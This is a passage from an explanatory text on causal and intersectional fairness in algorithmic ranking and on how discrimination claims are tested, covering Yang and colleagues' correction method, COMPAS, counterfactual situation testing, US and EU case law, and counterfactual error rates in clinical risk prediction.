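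A variation in the longer 2020 version of the paper, *Causal intersectionality for fair ranking*, complicates the argument about the burden of proof. In this variation, Black applicants are slightly stronger, perhaps because they have more experience of similar jobs. Being Black adds 0.1 to lifting ability and so 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 to the score, which cancels the direct penalty. If lifting ability is not resolving, the method finds no overall effect of race and corrects nothing. If it is resolving, Black applicants gain 0.08 relative to white ones, so the employer's opponents would now want lifting ability to count as a legitimate mediator.

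### Subtracting the group average

When no mediator is resolving, the whole correction reduces to simple arithmetic. Let m(r, g) be the average score of people with race r and gender g, and let U₁ and U₂ average zero. Substituting the equation for X into the equation for Y gives

Y = m(r, g) + b₁U₁ + U₂

Moving a person to a reference group with race r₀ and gender g₀ changes only the first term, so

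corrected score = Y − m(r, g) + m(r₀, g₀)

The method takes a person's score, subtracts the average of their own group and adds the average of the reference group. For the Black woman who scored 47, this gives 47 − 49.5 + 89.5 = 87, the same answer as the three-step counterfactual calculation. Everyone has the same reference average added to their score, so the choice of reference group can't affect the order. Anyone with the scores and group labels could produce the ranking without the causal diagram, estimated coefficients or knowledge of the mediators.

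A resolving mediator also leads to a fixed adjustment for each group, but its size is the direct effect, which can't be calculated from the group averages alone. In the running example, Black women gain 20 points relative to white men if experience is resolving and 40 if it isn't. The 40 is the difference between the two groups' averages, but to get the 20, the analyst must also know how much of that difference passes through experience.

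Either way, the method in effect gives everyone in a group the same bonus, and it keeps the order of people within the group, as the 2020 version of the paper notes. If an employer marks down only those Black women who have foreign accents, giving all Black women the same bonus will not correct that.

The method's causal content is therefore its choice of mediators and two assumptions that justify the arithmetic. The first is that group averages differ only because of the effects of race and gender. This fails in the earlier example of recruiters in two cities, where part of the gap came from where applicants lived, and subtracting group averages would remove that part too. The second is that a person's U₁ and U₂ would have been the same if their race or gender had been different.

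The correction also depends on the form of the equations. Yang and colleagues multiply protected attributes by one another but not by the mediator, so a year of experience adds the same number of points for every group. If a year earned white men ten points and Black women five, the correction would vary from person to person, and the order of the ranking could depend on the reference group.

The reference group can matter even with Yang and colleagues' own equations if a mediator is resolving for only one attribute. Suppose experience in the running example is resolving for race but not for gender. If the analyst treats everyone as white men, neither white men's nor Black men's scores change. If the analyst treats everyone as Black women, white men lose 20 points and Black men lose 30, because being a woman reduces experience only for Black people in this model. Black men end up ten points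 further behind white men than before. Yang and colleagues describe the choice of group as "essentially arbitrary", which is true when the mediator has the same status for both attributes but not in this case.

### COMPAS

Yang and colleagues also applied the method to the COMPAS risk scores of 4,162 defendants with at least one prior arrest. They ranked people from lowest to highest risk, as a court might do to decide whom to release or help first. The number of prior arrests was the mediator. In the original ranking, men did better than women among white defendants but worse than women among Black defendants.

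| | Share of all defendants | Share of the first 500, 1,000 or 1,500 places before correction |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 25% | 33–38% |
| Black men | 59% | 46–49% |
| White women | 6% | 7–8% |
| Black women | 10% | 8–10% |

Prior arrests are a disputed basis for the ranking, since heavier policing of Black neighbourhoods would inflate them. When Yang and colleagues treated arrests as resolving, both Black groups gained places and white men lost many. When they treated arrests as non-resolving, the first 500 places all went to Black defendants, but each group's share of the first 1,000 and 1,500 was close to its share of all defendants. Utility, measured by the original scores, fell by 3 to 8 percent in the first case and 3 to 10 percent in the second. These losses are hard to interpret because they are calculated from scores that the method assumes are biased.

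The group-average formula probably explains the first 500 places. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and Black defendants have higher averages. A Black defendant with a score of 1 is therefore further below their group's average than a white defendant with the same score, and moves ahead after the correction. But nobody can score below 1, so the records don't indicate which white defendants with a 1 would have scored lower on a scale that extended further down. A model with additive errors fits such data badly at the lowest scores, where the court would start releasing people.

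### Is counterfactual fairness just demographic parity?

If subtracting group averages is enough to make a ranking counterfactually fair, it is unclear what the causal theory adds. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argued in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that it adds very little. They claimed that every counterfactually fair predictor satisfies demographic parity, and that a trivial change makes any predictor that satisfies demographic parity counterfactually fair.

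For their first claim, they assume that the unobserved factors have the same distribution in every group. A counterfactually fair prediction that uses only those factors doesn't change when the attribute changes, so its distribution is also the same in every group, which is demographic parity. Kusner and colleagues had described a similar link in an appendix to their original paper, for cases where an analyst can work out the unobserved factors exactly from a person's attributes and record.

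Silva accepts this argument for the simplest kind of causal model but not in general. Counterfactual fairness also lets a tool use characteristics that the protected attribute doesn't affect, and these may still differ between groups. Suppose a tool accepts everyone over 40. Race doesn't affect age, so the tool is counterfactually fair with respect to race. But if the Black applicants in the data happen to be younger, it accepts fewer of them. An earlier proof showed that counterfactual fairness implies several group criteria, including equalised odds, under conditions that rule out this kind of background association. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026) argues that images often don't meet those conditions, because a protected attribute in an image is a visual characteristic that other features can influence.

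The main dispute is over the second claim. Rosenblatt and Witter start with any predictor that satisfies demographic parity and treat its output as the person's unobserved factor. They then define a new predictor that outputs this factor. Because the factor has the same distribution in every group and doesn't change when the protected attribute is changed, they conclude that the new predictor is counterfactually fair.

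Silva replies that calling a number an unobserved factor doesn't make it a cause of anything. The factors in a causal model must help to produce a person's experience or test results, and the proof doesn't ensure that the predictor's output does. His counterexample uses a predictor that measures how far a person is above or below their group's average, in units of the group's standard deviation. If scores follow a bell curve, the predictor's output has the same distribution in every group, so it satisfies demographic parity. Whether it is counterfactually fair depends on the correlation, ρ, between the scores a person would get as a member of one group and as a member of the other.

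If someone scores two standard deviations above her group's average and ρ is 1, she would be equally far above average in the other group, and the predictor treats her fairly. If ρ is 0.5, she would be expected to score only one standard deviation above the other group's average, and her actual score there could be well above or below that. No data, even from an experiment, can determine ρ, because each person's score is observed in only one group.

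This counterexample applies to Yang and colleagues' method, since the predictor is their correction without a resolving mediator, apart from the division by the standard deviation. Their equations give each person the same U₁ and U₂ whatever their race and gender, so they assume that ρ equals 1. Silva agrees that under assumptions this strong, a predictor built only to satisfy demographic parity can be counterfactually fair, as with a linear predictor in a simple linear model. That result depends on these assumptions, and even they don't make every policy with equal acceptance rates fair. An employer who accepted the top half of white men and the bottom half of Black women would satisfy demographic parity between the two groups, yet would have made the opposite decision about each of these people had they belonged to the other group.

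Much of the disagreement is about who chooses the causal model, and when. Rosenblatt and Witter are right that some model makes any equal-rate predictor look fair. But they acknowledge that they start with only a predictor and can build a model of their choice around it, and they cite work showing that the result fails when the model is given in advance. Silva is right that the result doesn't establish fairness to actual people, which depends on the model that describes them. A regulator could conclude from Rosenblatt and Witter's result that a company's claim of counterfactual fairness means little if the company also chose the model.

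The two criteria differ more once some mediators are resolving. As Silva notes, path-specific versions of counterfactual fairness have no simple connection to demographic parity. The moving company's corrected ranking is meant to select fewer women because it still reflects differences in lifting ability, so comparing overall selection rates cannot show whether the correction is the right size.

Rosenblatt and Witter also compared methods on the law-school data, with four groups defined by race and gender. One of their simple alternatives takes each prediction's distance from its group's average, divides it by the group's standard deviation and rescales the result to the whole population. It had a typical error of 0.919 and passed a statistical test for equal distributions across the four groups. Of their versions of Kusner and colleagues' two causal models, one had an error of 0.936 and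 passed the test, while the other had an error of 0.908 and failed it badly.

Rosenblatt and Witter took the failure as evidence against the method, while Silva objects that results from a badly specified causal model can't be used to judge the definition of fairness. One possible fault is that the equations include race and sex but not their product, as in Kusner and colleagues' original version. The correction can then leave differences between the four combined groups, as it does in the running example.

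The simple alternatives also keep everyone in the same order within each group, whereas the causal models considerably reshuffled a sample of 40 Black men. Rosenblatt and Witter regard a stable order as a sign of trustworthiness. Silva questions why a fair ranking should follow the order of an unfair one, particularly when different unfair predictors may produce different orders. Yang and colleagues' method meets Rosenblatt and Witter's standard, because giving everyone in a group the same bonus never changes the order within it.

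### Ranking people whose race and gender are unknown

So far we have assumed that the analyst knows everyone's race and gender. Employers often don't, and European data-protection law restricts their use of some of this information. One possible solution is to correct past records, train a ranking model on them, and apply the model to new applicants without correcting their data.

Yang and colleagues tried this with the moving company. They measured average precision, which is high when a model ranks the right people near the top.

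| Training data | New applicants' data uncorrected | New applicants' data corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 77% | – |
| Corrected, lifting ability resolving | 68% | 83% |
| Corrected, lifting ability not resolving | 27% | 91% |

The paper defines the right people as those with the highest observed scores, but this definition can hardly apply to the 91 percent figure, because a ranking that raises women by 0.92 points relative to men would have to replace many of the men at the top of the original ranking. The target was probably the corrected ranking. If so, the figures measure how well the model reproduces the correction, not how well the people it picks would do the job. The drop from 91 to 27 percent would then mean that most of the correction is lost when the model is given women's actual lifting ability and can't adjust for it.

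Rus, de Rijke and Yates (2023), in *Counterfactual Representations for Intersectional Fair Ranking in Recruitment*, tested the approach on online biographies from 28 occupations. They grouped people by gender and by whether their names suggested a European nationality or an African, Asian or Latin American one. They scored each person by how similar the biography was to the job title, as measured by a language tool known to reproduce stereotypes.

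A single causal model for all occupations hardly changed the rankings, and where it did, it helped European men. This may be because the formula uses group averages. If women score too low as software engineers and too high as dietitians, their average across all occupations hides both biases. A separate model for each occupation worked better, as did a single model that included occupation as a variable. With separate models, the share of African, Asian and Latin American women in the top ten rose from zero to 6 percent for software engineers and fell from 74 to 52 percent for dietitians. But the correction didn't always help, as the same group's share fell from 6 to 2 percent among accountants.

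Rus and colleagues then trained a ranking model on the corrected data. Its agreement with the target ranking was 48 percent on uncorrected data, no worse than before, and 57 percent on corrected data. Without access to gender and nationality, the model improved the position of at least one underrepresented group in 11 occupations but worsened the imbalance in some others. The results may not apply to real recruitment, because the biographies contained little about education or work experience and nobody in the data had applied for a job.

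*A Study of Pre-processing Fairness Intervention Methods for Ranking People* (Rus, de Rijke and Yates, 2024) compared the causal method with two non-causal methods. Of the three, only the causal method required protected attributes when ranking new people.

Rus, Yates and de Rijke (2026) reported the least favourable results for Yang and colleagues' method in *Judiciously Reducing Sub-group Comparisons for Learning Intersectional Fair Representations*, presented at ECIR 2026, a conference on search technology. They found that the method "consistently underperforms" on COMPAS, the biographies and a survey of Americans' use of medical care. They measured the share of top places that went to the worst-represented group and scored ranking quality on a scale with a maximum of 1.

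| | Share of worst-represented group, before and after | Ranking quality, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 10% → 11% | 1.00 → 0.97 |
| Biographies | 11% → 11% | 0.71 → 0.71 |
| Medical survey, two attributes | 17% → 16% | 0.75 → 0.30 |

iFair, an older non-causal method that aims to treat people with similar qualifications alike, raised the group's share to 15 percent on COMPAS and 22 percent on the medical survey, with little or no loss of quality. Rus and colleagues' own methods aren't causal either. They adjust the data to bring groups closer together, and save time by comparing only some pairs of groups. Comparing every group with the most disadvantaged one worked best on the medical survey, raising that group's share to 24 percent. Yang and colleagues' method had one clear advantage, which was speed. It took about a second, while most of the others took many minutes.

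These tests evaluate a causal method by a statistical standard, how well each group is represented at the top. A causal method that left legitimate differences in place would score poorly even if it worked perfectly. But this can't fully explain the results for the medical survey, where the quality of the ranking fell sharply without any gain in representation.

The distribution of scores may also matter. In the version of the survey that Yang and colleagues used in 2020, a few people had hundreds of medical visits and the numbers dropped sharply after the top 20, so a group bonus of a few visits would barely affect who came first. They used a more flexible model, in which the effect of age could differ between the four groups. *Causal intersectionality for fair ranking* reports that this evened out the groups' selection rates and greatly increased the rate for Black women, but lost 14 to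 19 percent of the original scores at the top.

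## How would a legal claim of intersectional discrimination be tested?

An applicant who sues over a rejection can argue that the employer treated her worse because of a protected attribute, or that one of its requirements excludes people like her more often than others. US law calls these theories disparate treatment and disparate impact. Disparate treatment is a causal claim that race, sex or both affected the decision. Disparate impact claims start from a disparity between groups, so group statistics are the natural first evidence. EU law similarly distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination.

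### Two theories in one statute

Both theories apply under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employers to discriminate because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), in which a power company required a high-school diploma and passing test scores for its better jobs. Congress wrote the theory into the statute in 1991. The applicant must identify a particular practice and show that it causes a disparity. The employer can reply that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. The applicant can still win if the employer refuses to adopt a less harmful alternative.

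Disparate impact therefore also involves a causal question, which is whether the practice caused the disparity. The applicant does not have to show that her own race or sex influenced anyone.

The hiring tool in the running example could give rise to both claims. Its deductions from Black women's scores are disparate treatment, and its reliance on experience could be disparate impact. The employer could defend against the disparate impact claim by proving that experience matters for the job, but business necessity is not a defence to the disparate treatment claim.

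### Jefferies, Lam and the but-for test

After DeGraffenreid, other federal courts rejected the idea that a plaintiff must claim race and sex discrimination separately. In *Jefferies v. Harris County Community Action Association* (1980), a Black woman had lost a promotion to a Black man, which undermined her claim of race discrimination. The Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit held that an employer can discriminate against Black women without discriminating against Black men or white women. The employer therefore could not defeat her combined claim by showing that it treated those two groups well.

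*Lam v. University of Hawaii* (1994) concerned a woman of Vietnamese descent who had applied to direct a law school's programme in Pacific and Asian legal studies. The trial judge saw no bias in the first search, partly because the hiring committee had thought well of an Asian man and a white woman. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit disagreed and criticised the judge for testing for racism and sexism separately, as if they were open to "almost mathematical treatment". It pointed out that Asian women face stereotypes that Asian men and white women do not.

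Some judges worried that combining traits would create too many subgroups to manage. For this reason, a district court in Washington, D.C., accepted combinations of two traits but no more in *Judge v. Marsh* (1986). Since January 2025, California's civil rights statutes have expressly covered discrimination based on any combination of protected characteristics.

The Supreme Court has not ruled on combined race and sex claims, but in *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020) it explained how to identify a cause under Title VII. It held that firing someone for being gay or transgender is sex discrimination. The Court's but-for test is to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". An outcome can have several but-for causes, and an employer can't escape liability by pointing to another one. In the Court's example, an employer who fires women who are fans of the Yankees baseball team,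 but keeps men who are fans, commits sex discrimination even though most of the women keep their jobs.

This reasoning helps many people with combined claims. In the running example, 20 of every 100 Black women are rejected only because of the tool's deductions. The tool would accept all 20 if they were Black men with the same experience, and would also accept ten of them if they were white women with the same experience. Each of the 20 could therefore win a claim of sex discrimination without any doctrine of combined discrimination.

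The test still fails the people Crenshaw was concerned about, who would be kept out by either trait alone. For example, if a tool deducts ten points for being Black and ten for being a woman, a Black woman who falls 15 points short of the cut-off would still fall five points short as a white woman or as a Black man.

Under Title VII, she could also try to show that race or sex was a "motivating factor" in the decision. Since 1991 that has been enough for a plaintiff to win, even if other factors also played a part, and each deduction did lower her score. But an employer avoids damages if it proves that it would have made the same decision without the unlawful factor. A court that considered race and sex separately could accept that proof for each one. *Jefferies* and *Lam* avoid this result by treating the combination of race and sex as the unlawful factor, which amounts to changing both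 traits at once.

### New York's audits and the federal retreat

An intersectional disparate-impact claim requires figures for combined groups, which employers seldom publish. New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021, enforced since July 2023, requires these figures for some hiring software. An employer that screens candidates with an automated tool must have an independent auditor check it for bias within the year before use and must publish a summary of the results.

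The auditor calculates the selection rate for each category and divides it by the rate of the category that the tool selects most often. The city's rules call the result the impact ratio, and require it for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for every combination of the two. For a tool that only gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each category that scores above the median. The two hiring tools from the earlier sections would have these impact ratios:

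| | Tool with 400 applicants | Gerrymandered tool |
|---|---|---|
| Women, compared with men | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Black applicants, compared with white applicants | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| White men | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| Black men | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| White women | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Black women | 0.33 | 0.43 |

Without the last four rows, the table would show no disparity for the gerrymandered tool. However, Local Law 144 doesn't cover age or disability. An auditor may also leave a category out of the calculation if it makes up less than 2 percent of the data, although the summary must still give its size and selection rate. Seven racial and ethnic categories and two sexes make 14 combinations, so some are likely to be small. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.33 has complied, though an applicant might use the figure as evidence in a disparate-impact suit.

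She would probably have to bring that suit herself. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directed federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles complaints under Title VII, then told its staff to close all pending complaints based only on disparate impact by the end of September. In December the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money. None of these steps changed Title VII, which only Congress can amend, but they leave disparate-impact enforcement in 2026 mainly to private plaintiffs and the states.

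*Mobley v. Workday* is a private suit over hiring software. The plaintiff, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, claims that Workday's screening tools disadvantaged him because of his race, age and disability. In May 2025 a federal judge in California allowed the age claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action. Each of the three grounds falls under a different statute, which makes it harder to argue that the harm came from their combination.

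### Parris v. Trinity College Dublin

The European Union's highest court considered a claim of combined discrimination in a pension case. *ECJ 24 November 2016, case C-443/15 (Parris), Sex discrimination* (2017), a report in an employment law journal, sets out the facts. David Parris lectured at Trinity College Dublin from 1972 to 2010 and had lived with his male partner for over 30 years. The college's pension scheme paid a survivor's pension only if the member had married or entered a civil partnership before turning 60. Parris registered a civil partnership in the United Kingdom in 2009, when he was 63. Ireland did not recognise civil partnerships until January 2011, so a gay employee born before 1951 could not have met the condition under Irish law.

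An Irish court asked whether the rule discriminated by sexual orientation, by age, or by the two combined. The Court of Justice answered no to all three. EU law left marital status to the member states, so Ireland did not have to offer civil partnerships before 2011 or make them retroactive. The age limit was lawful for similar reasons. The Court rejected the combined claim, holding that no new category of discrimination exists where a claimant has not established discrimination on either ground alone.

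Advocate General Juliane Kokott, who advised the Court, had recommended the opposite. According to *Same-sex survivor pensions in the CJEU (Parris) and the UKSC (Walker)* (Wintemute, 2017), she found indirect discrimination by sexual orientation and direct discrimination by age. If the Court rejected both, she was prepared to find indirect discrimination based on the combination. Wintemute, a law professor, suggests that the Court was wrong to find no discrimination by sexual orientation.

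The Court's third answer is mistaken as a general principle about disparities. A tool can have equal acceptance rates for each attribute and very unequal ones for their combinations, as the gerrymandered tool does. If "no discrimination" on each ground means no disparity on each ground, there can still be a disparity on the two grounds combined.

But *Parris* was not such a case. Each trait was a but-for cause of the exclusion, so the one-at-a-time test would have identified both. If Parris had been straight, he could have married his partner before he was 60. If he had been born a few years later, he could have entered a civil partnership in time. The Court reached its result by attributing the obstacle to Irish marriage law instead of the pension scheme. A causal model would not have settled that dispute, because both sides could have accepted the same diagram and still disagreed about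 which cause the college had to answer for.

### The Pay Transparency Directive

EU legislation now recognises intersectional discrimination, but only in a limited area. The European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) on pay transparency defines it as discrimination based on a combination of sex and any other ground protected by two older directives (racial or ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation). According to the preamble, groups at risk include women with disabilities, Roma women, and young or elderly women, and courts should be able to consider the combination when they recognise discrimination, choose a comparator, assess proportionality, and set compensation or penalties.

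The definition applies only to pay, and one of the combined grounds must be sex. Parris's combination of age and sexual orientation would still fall outside it, and so would a Black woman's complaint that a hiring tool rejected her. The European Parliament's summary, *Equal pay for equal work between men and women*, describes the directive's provisions as minimum requirements, so member states can offer broader protection. They had until June 2026 to put the directive into national law.

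Discrimination on combined grounds is also hard to prove with statistics under the directive, because employers don't have to collect data on any protected ground other than sex. A company's published figures could show equal pay for men and women while Roma women earned far less than everyone else. By contrast, New York's Local Law 144 requires figures for combined groups but doesn't define discrimination.

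A worker without such figures can still use a comparator, someone in a similar position whom the employer treated better. The directive's preamble allows a hypothetical comparator when no real one exists, so a woman in a job done only by women can argue about how her employer would have paid a man. This is a counterfactual, and the directive gives no method for calculating it.

### Counterfactual situation testing

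Alvarez and Ruggieri developed counterfactual situation testing, a way to calculate such a comparator from an organisation's records, with indirect discrimination under EU law in mind. In ordinary situation testing, investigators send out testers who are alike except for one protected attribute and see whether an employer or landlord treats them differently. An older data-mining version searches the records for real people who resemble the complainant. The counterfactual version changes which people count as similar. For a woman refused a bank loan, it works as follows.

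1. Use a causal model to calculate her male counterpart, with the salary and account balance she would have had as a man.
2. Find the *k* women in the records whose finances are closest to hers. They form the control group.
3. Find the *k* men whose finances are closest to her counterpart's. They form the test group.
4. Subtract the share of the test group that the bank rejected from the share of the control group that it rejected.
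5. Calculate a confidence interval for this difference, to judge whether it could be due to chance.

Alvarez and Ruggieri measure how close two people are by dividing their difference on each characteristic by that characteristic's range in the data, then averaging the results. For a non-numeric characteristic, such as occupation, the difference is 0 if the two people match and 1 if they don't. They leave the protected attribute and the bank's decision out of the matching.

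Let p_c be the share of the control group that the bank rejected and p_t the share of the test group. At the usual 5 percent level, the lower end of the interval is

(p_c − p_t) − 1.645 × √[(p_c(1 − p_c) + p_t(1 − p_t)) / k]

The difference in rejection rates is statistically significant if its confidence interval starts above zero, or above a tolerance that a court has set. In one of the paper's cases, the bank rejected 13 of 16 women and none of 16 men, counting the complainant and her counterpart as members of their groups. The difference is 0.81, and the interval starts at 0.65.

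In another case, the bank rejected all 16 women and 15 of the 16 men. The difference in rejection rates is 0.06, and its interval starts below zero. Counterfactual fairness, which compares only the complainant and her hypothetical male counterpart, would classify this as unfair because the bank rejects her and would accept him. But the bank rejected all 15 real men who resemble him, so the larger comparison shows that her case may be an exception.

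The formula works badly at the extremes. If the bank rejected all 16 women and accepted all 16 men, the interval would have zero width, wrongly implying certainty from a sample of 32 people. Alvarez and Ruggieri mention that other methods exist for small samples.

### What the two tests detect

Alvarez and Ruggieri first compared the tests on 5,000 simulated loan applications, 1,712 of them from women. The bank approved a loan if salary plus five times the account balance exceeded 225,000. It ignored gender, but the simulation gave women lower salaries and balances because of their gender. Alvarez and Ruggieri report in a 2023 version of the paper that the bank rejected 60.9 percent of women and 39.2 percent of men. It would have rejected 38.7 percent of the women if they had had the salaries and balances the simulation would have given them as men.

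With 15 people in each group, ordinary situation testing found 55 cases of discrimination, and the counterfactual test found 288, including those 55. In the additional cases, the bank rejected on average 92 percent of the women in the control group and 99 percent of the men with similar finances. It rejected 5 percent of the men who resembled the women's counterparts.

The experiment contained no real cases of disparate treatment, because the bank's rule gives a man and a woman with identical finances the same decision. The 55 cases that testing found probably come from imperfect matches near the cut-off. In these cases, the average finances of the women's groups score about 224,800 on the bank's formula, just too low for a loan, and those of the men's groups score about 227,900, just high enough. The paper's appendix supports this explanation. Ordinary testing also found 45 women who seemed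 to be treated unusually well, and matching errors should go in both directions.

The 288 cases are more relevant to a claim of indirect discrimination because they show that the bank's neutral rule passes on a disadvantage that women already have. Alvarez and Ruggieri stress that this is only initial evidence, since the bank could still justify its use of salaries and balances as a business requirement. They also note that nobody has yet used causal fairness methods outside academic research, so it is uncertain whether a court would accept the calculation.

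Some of the cases would make odd lawsuits because the complainant got her loan. When the complainant and her counterpart count as members of their groups, the test finds 420 cases, 44 more than counterfactual fairness does. Alvarez and Ruggieri present these 44 as discrimination that counterfactual fairness misses. But the men's groups in these cases contain no rejections, so the bank would have accepted every counterpart. Counterfactual fairness found no difference between each woman and her counterpart, so the bank must have accepted all 44 women too. Their cases show only that the bank rejected other women like them.

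The woman in the first section's lending example, whose salary was 35,000, has the opposite problem. Under the bank's formula, her finances come to 70,240 and her male counterpart's to 120,056, so the bank would reject both. It would very likely also reject the men closest to him. If so, the test would find no discrimination against her.

### The law-school experiment

Alvarez and Ruggieri then used the survey of 21,790 US law students that Kusner and colleagues had used. Of these students, 43.8 percent were women, 16.1 percent were non-white, and 8.4 percent were non-white women. The researchers invented an admissions rule, based on the typical entry requirements of Yale's law school, that weights college grades at 0.6 and the law school admission test score at 0.4. Test scores dominate this rule, so even an applicant with a perfect 4.0 grade average needs 46 of the 48 points on the test.

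The rule accepts 505 people, or 2.3 percent. The paper gives each group's successes as a share of all applicants, which makes some of the gaps look larger than they are. Converted to acceptance rates within each group, the figures are about 1.8 percent for women, 2.7 percent for men, and roughly 1 percent for non-white applicants and 0.7 percent for non-white women.

The table shows the number of cases with 15 people in each group. Multiple discrimination requires one finding for race and another for gender, while intersectional discrimination requires one finding for the combined attribute, here being a non-white woman. In this table, the counterfactual test does not count the complainant or her counterpart.

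| | Race | Gender | Multiple | Intersectional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary situation testing | 33 | 77 | 5 | 14 |
| Counterfactual fairness | 231 | 56 | 5 | 113 |
| Counterfactual situation testing | 256 | 78 | 8 | 130 |

Ordinary and counterfactual testing give very different results for race but nearly the same results for gender. This is probably because gender has little effect on grades and test scores in the causal model, so a woman's male counterpart has grades and scores much like hers.

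The counts also depend on *k*, the size of each group. With 250 people in each group instead of 15, the counterfactual test finds 503 cases for race, 493 for gender, 40 for multiple discrimination and 199 for intersectional discrimination. Larger groups include people who are less like the complainant or her counterpart. If the groups included all the women and all the men, the test would measure the gap in their acceptance rates, which is demographic parity. The choice of *k* therefore determines how individual the claim is. A *k* of 30 is common in situation testing without algorithms, but a court would have to decide which value to use.

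### Does testing each attribute separately miss intersectional cases?

All eight women identified by the test for multiple discrimination were among the 130 identified by the test for intersectional discrimination, so the first test missed 122. Alvarez and Ruggieri conclude that testing for multiple discrimination fails to capture intersectional discrimination. They call this the first evidence for a concern that legal scholars have had since Crenshaw.

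The difference in numbers is weak evidence, because the procedure for multiple discrimination requires two findings and the procedure for intersectional discrimination requires only one. Suppose an employer penalises Black applicants and ignores gender. The procedure for multiple discrimination identifies nobody, since no Black woman would do better as a man. The procedure for intersectional discrimination, with white men as the comparison, identifies every Black woman who lost a job because of her race. The second count is higher even though the combination of race and gender has no special effect.

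The same happens when two penalties add. Without its product terms, the running example's tool accepts 60 percent of white men, 50 percent of Black men and white women, and 40 percent of Black women. With exact counterfactuals, ten of every 100 Black women would be accepted if either attribute changed, and another ten only if both changed. The single-attribute procedure therefore finds ten cases and the intersectional procedure finds 20, even though the model has no interaction.

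Two findings together are never more common than either one alone, so probability theory predicts few multiple cases, although the researchers write that it would have led them to expect fewer intersectional cases than multiple ones. Their test of statistical significance widens the gap, because it uses a stricter threshold for each of the two findings in a multiple case than for the single finding in an intersectional case. Four of the eight multiple cases pass the test, as do all 130 intersectional cases.

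The paper's own figures suggest what happened to the 122 women. These are the average rejection rates in their control and test groups:

| Attribute changed | People like the complainant | People like her counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 96% | 94% |
| Race | 93% | 23% |
| Being a non-white woman | 93% | 1% |

Changing race made a very large difference for these women, and changing gender made almost none. Most of them could probably have brought an ordinary race discrimination claim. The race test identified 7.3 percent of all non-white applicants, and the intersectional test identified 7.1 percent of non-white women, so the intersectional test may largely have detected the effect of race again. Alvarez and Ruggieri accept that race was the dominant attribute, and mention that lawyers advise clients to rely on the dominant ground for this reason.

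Women whom the combined test identifies but both single tests miss, as in DeGraffenreid, would be evidence for the legal scholars' concern. The paper doesn't report how many such women there were, but the averages are consistent with a few.

The causal models could not have isolated an interaction. The separate tests use Kusner and colleagues' equations, which have no product term, so they might miss a disadvantage specific to non-white women. For the combined test, the researchers merged race and gender into one variable, which is 1 for non-white women and 0 for everyone else. That variable's coefficient combines the effects of race, gender and their interaction, so isolating the interaction would require a separate term for each in the same equation.

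Merging the attributes also makes the counterfactual ambiguous, because someone who is not a non-white woman could be a white man, a white woman or a non-white man. Alvarez and Ruggieri acknowledge that the counterfactual covers all three at once, and say that this adds randomness. In the law-school data, the comparison group is about 53 percent white men, 39 percent white women and 8 percent non-white men. Since 92 percent of the group is white, the test mostly measures what would happen if the complainant's race were different.

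The choice can decide a case. The Black woman in the running example scored 47 and needed 80 to get the job. She would have scored 87 as a white man, and 77 as either a white woman or a Black man. If the three groups are pooled in equal numbers, the method adds 33.3 points to her score, the difference between the pooled average of 82.8 and the Black women's average of 49.5. Her counterpart then scores 80.3 and gets the job. If only a fifth of the pooled group were white men, her counterpart would score 79 and be rejected, even though she and the tool were unchanged.

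A clearer procedure would estimate the effects of race, gender and their product together, then compare each complainant with three counterparts. The results would show whether she was disadvantaged because of her race, because of her gender, because either was enough, or only because of the combination. A court would still have to decide which comparison matters. Under *Jefferies*, good treatment of Black men and white women does not defeat a Black woman's claim, but the decision does not specify whom she should be compared with instead. The EU directive leaves the choice of comparator to national courts.

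## How are error rates compared when the decision changes the outcome?

An error rate compares predictions with what happened afterwards. In hospitals this comparison can go wrong because doctors act on the predictions. Suppose a risk score warns that a patient with COVID-19 will deteriorate, her doctors move her to a specialist unit, and she recovers. The warning was correct, but an auditor would count it as a false positive because the records pair a high-risk prediction with a good outcome. A group will have more of these apparent errors if doctors treat its members more often or if the treatment works better for them.

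*Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2019) describes a model that perfectly predicts which students will fail an exam without a tutor. Everyone who gets a tutor passes, but the sessions clash with girls' sports practice, so only boys attend. The model then appears to produce more false alarms for boys, although all its predictions were correct. The paper proposes measuring errors against the outcome each person would have had without the intervention. *An intersectional framework for counterfactual fairness in risk prediction* (Wastvedt, Huling and Wolfson, 2022) extends this idea to groups defined by more than one characteristic.

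### Errors measured against the untreated outcome

Let Ŷ = 1 mean that the score flags a patient as high-risk, D = 1 that doctors treat her, and Y = 1 that she has the bad outcome. Y⁰ is the outcome she would have had without treatment. A is her combination of protected attributes, and a is one such combination. The counterfactual false positive and false negative rates are

cFPR(a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y⁰ = 0, A = a)

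cFNR(a) = P(Ŷ = 0 | Y⁰ = 1, A = a)

The counterfactual false positive rate is the share of patients who are flagged among those who would have been fine without treatment. The counterfactual false negative rate is the share who are missed among those who needed treatment. If both rates are equal across groups, the score satisfies counterfactual equalised odds, which is ordinary equalised odds with Y⁰, the outcome without treatment, in place of the observed outcome Y.

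Suppose a hospital scores 100 patients from each combination of two races and two genders. In every group, 50 patients would deteriorate without treatment, and the score flags 40 of them. It also flags ten of the other 50 Black women, but only five of the other 50 patients in each of the remaining groups. Doctors treat 20 percent of the Black women whom the score flags and 80 percent of everyone else it flags. They treat nobody else, and the treatment always works. The rates for two of the groups are:

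| | White men | Black women |
|---|---|---|
| Observed false positive rate | 37 of 82 (45%) | 18 of 58 (31%) |
| Counterfactual false positive rate | 5 of 50 (10%) | 10 of 50 (20%) |
| Observed false negative rate | 10 of 18 (56%) | 10 of 42 (24%) |
| Counterfactual false negative rate | 10 of 50 (20%) | 10 of 50 (20%) |

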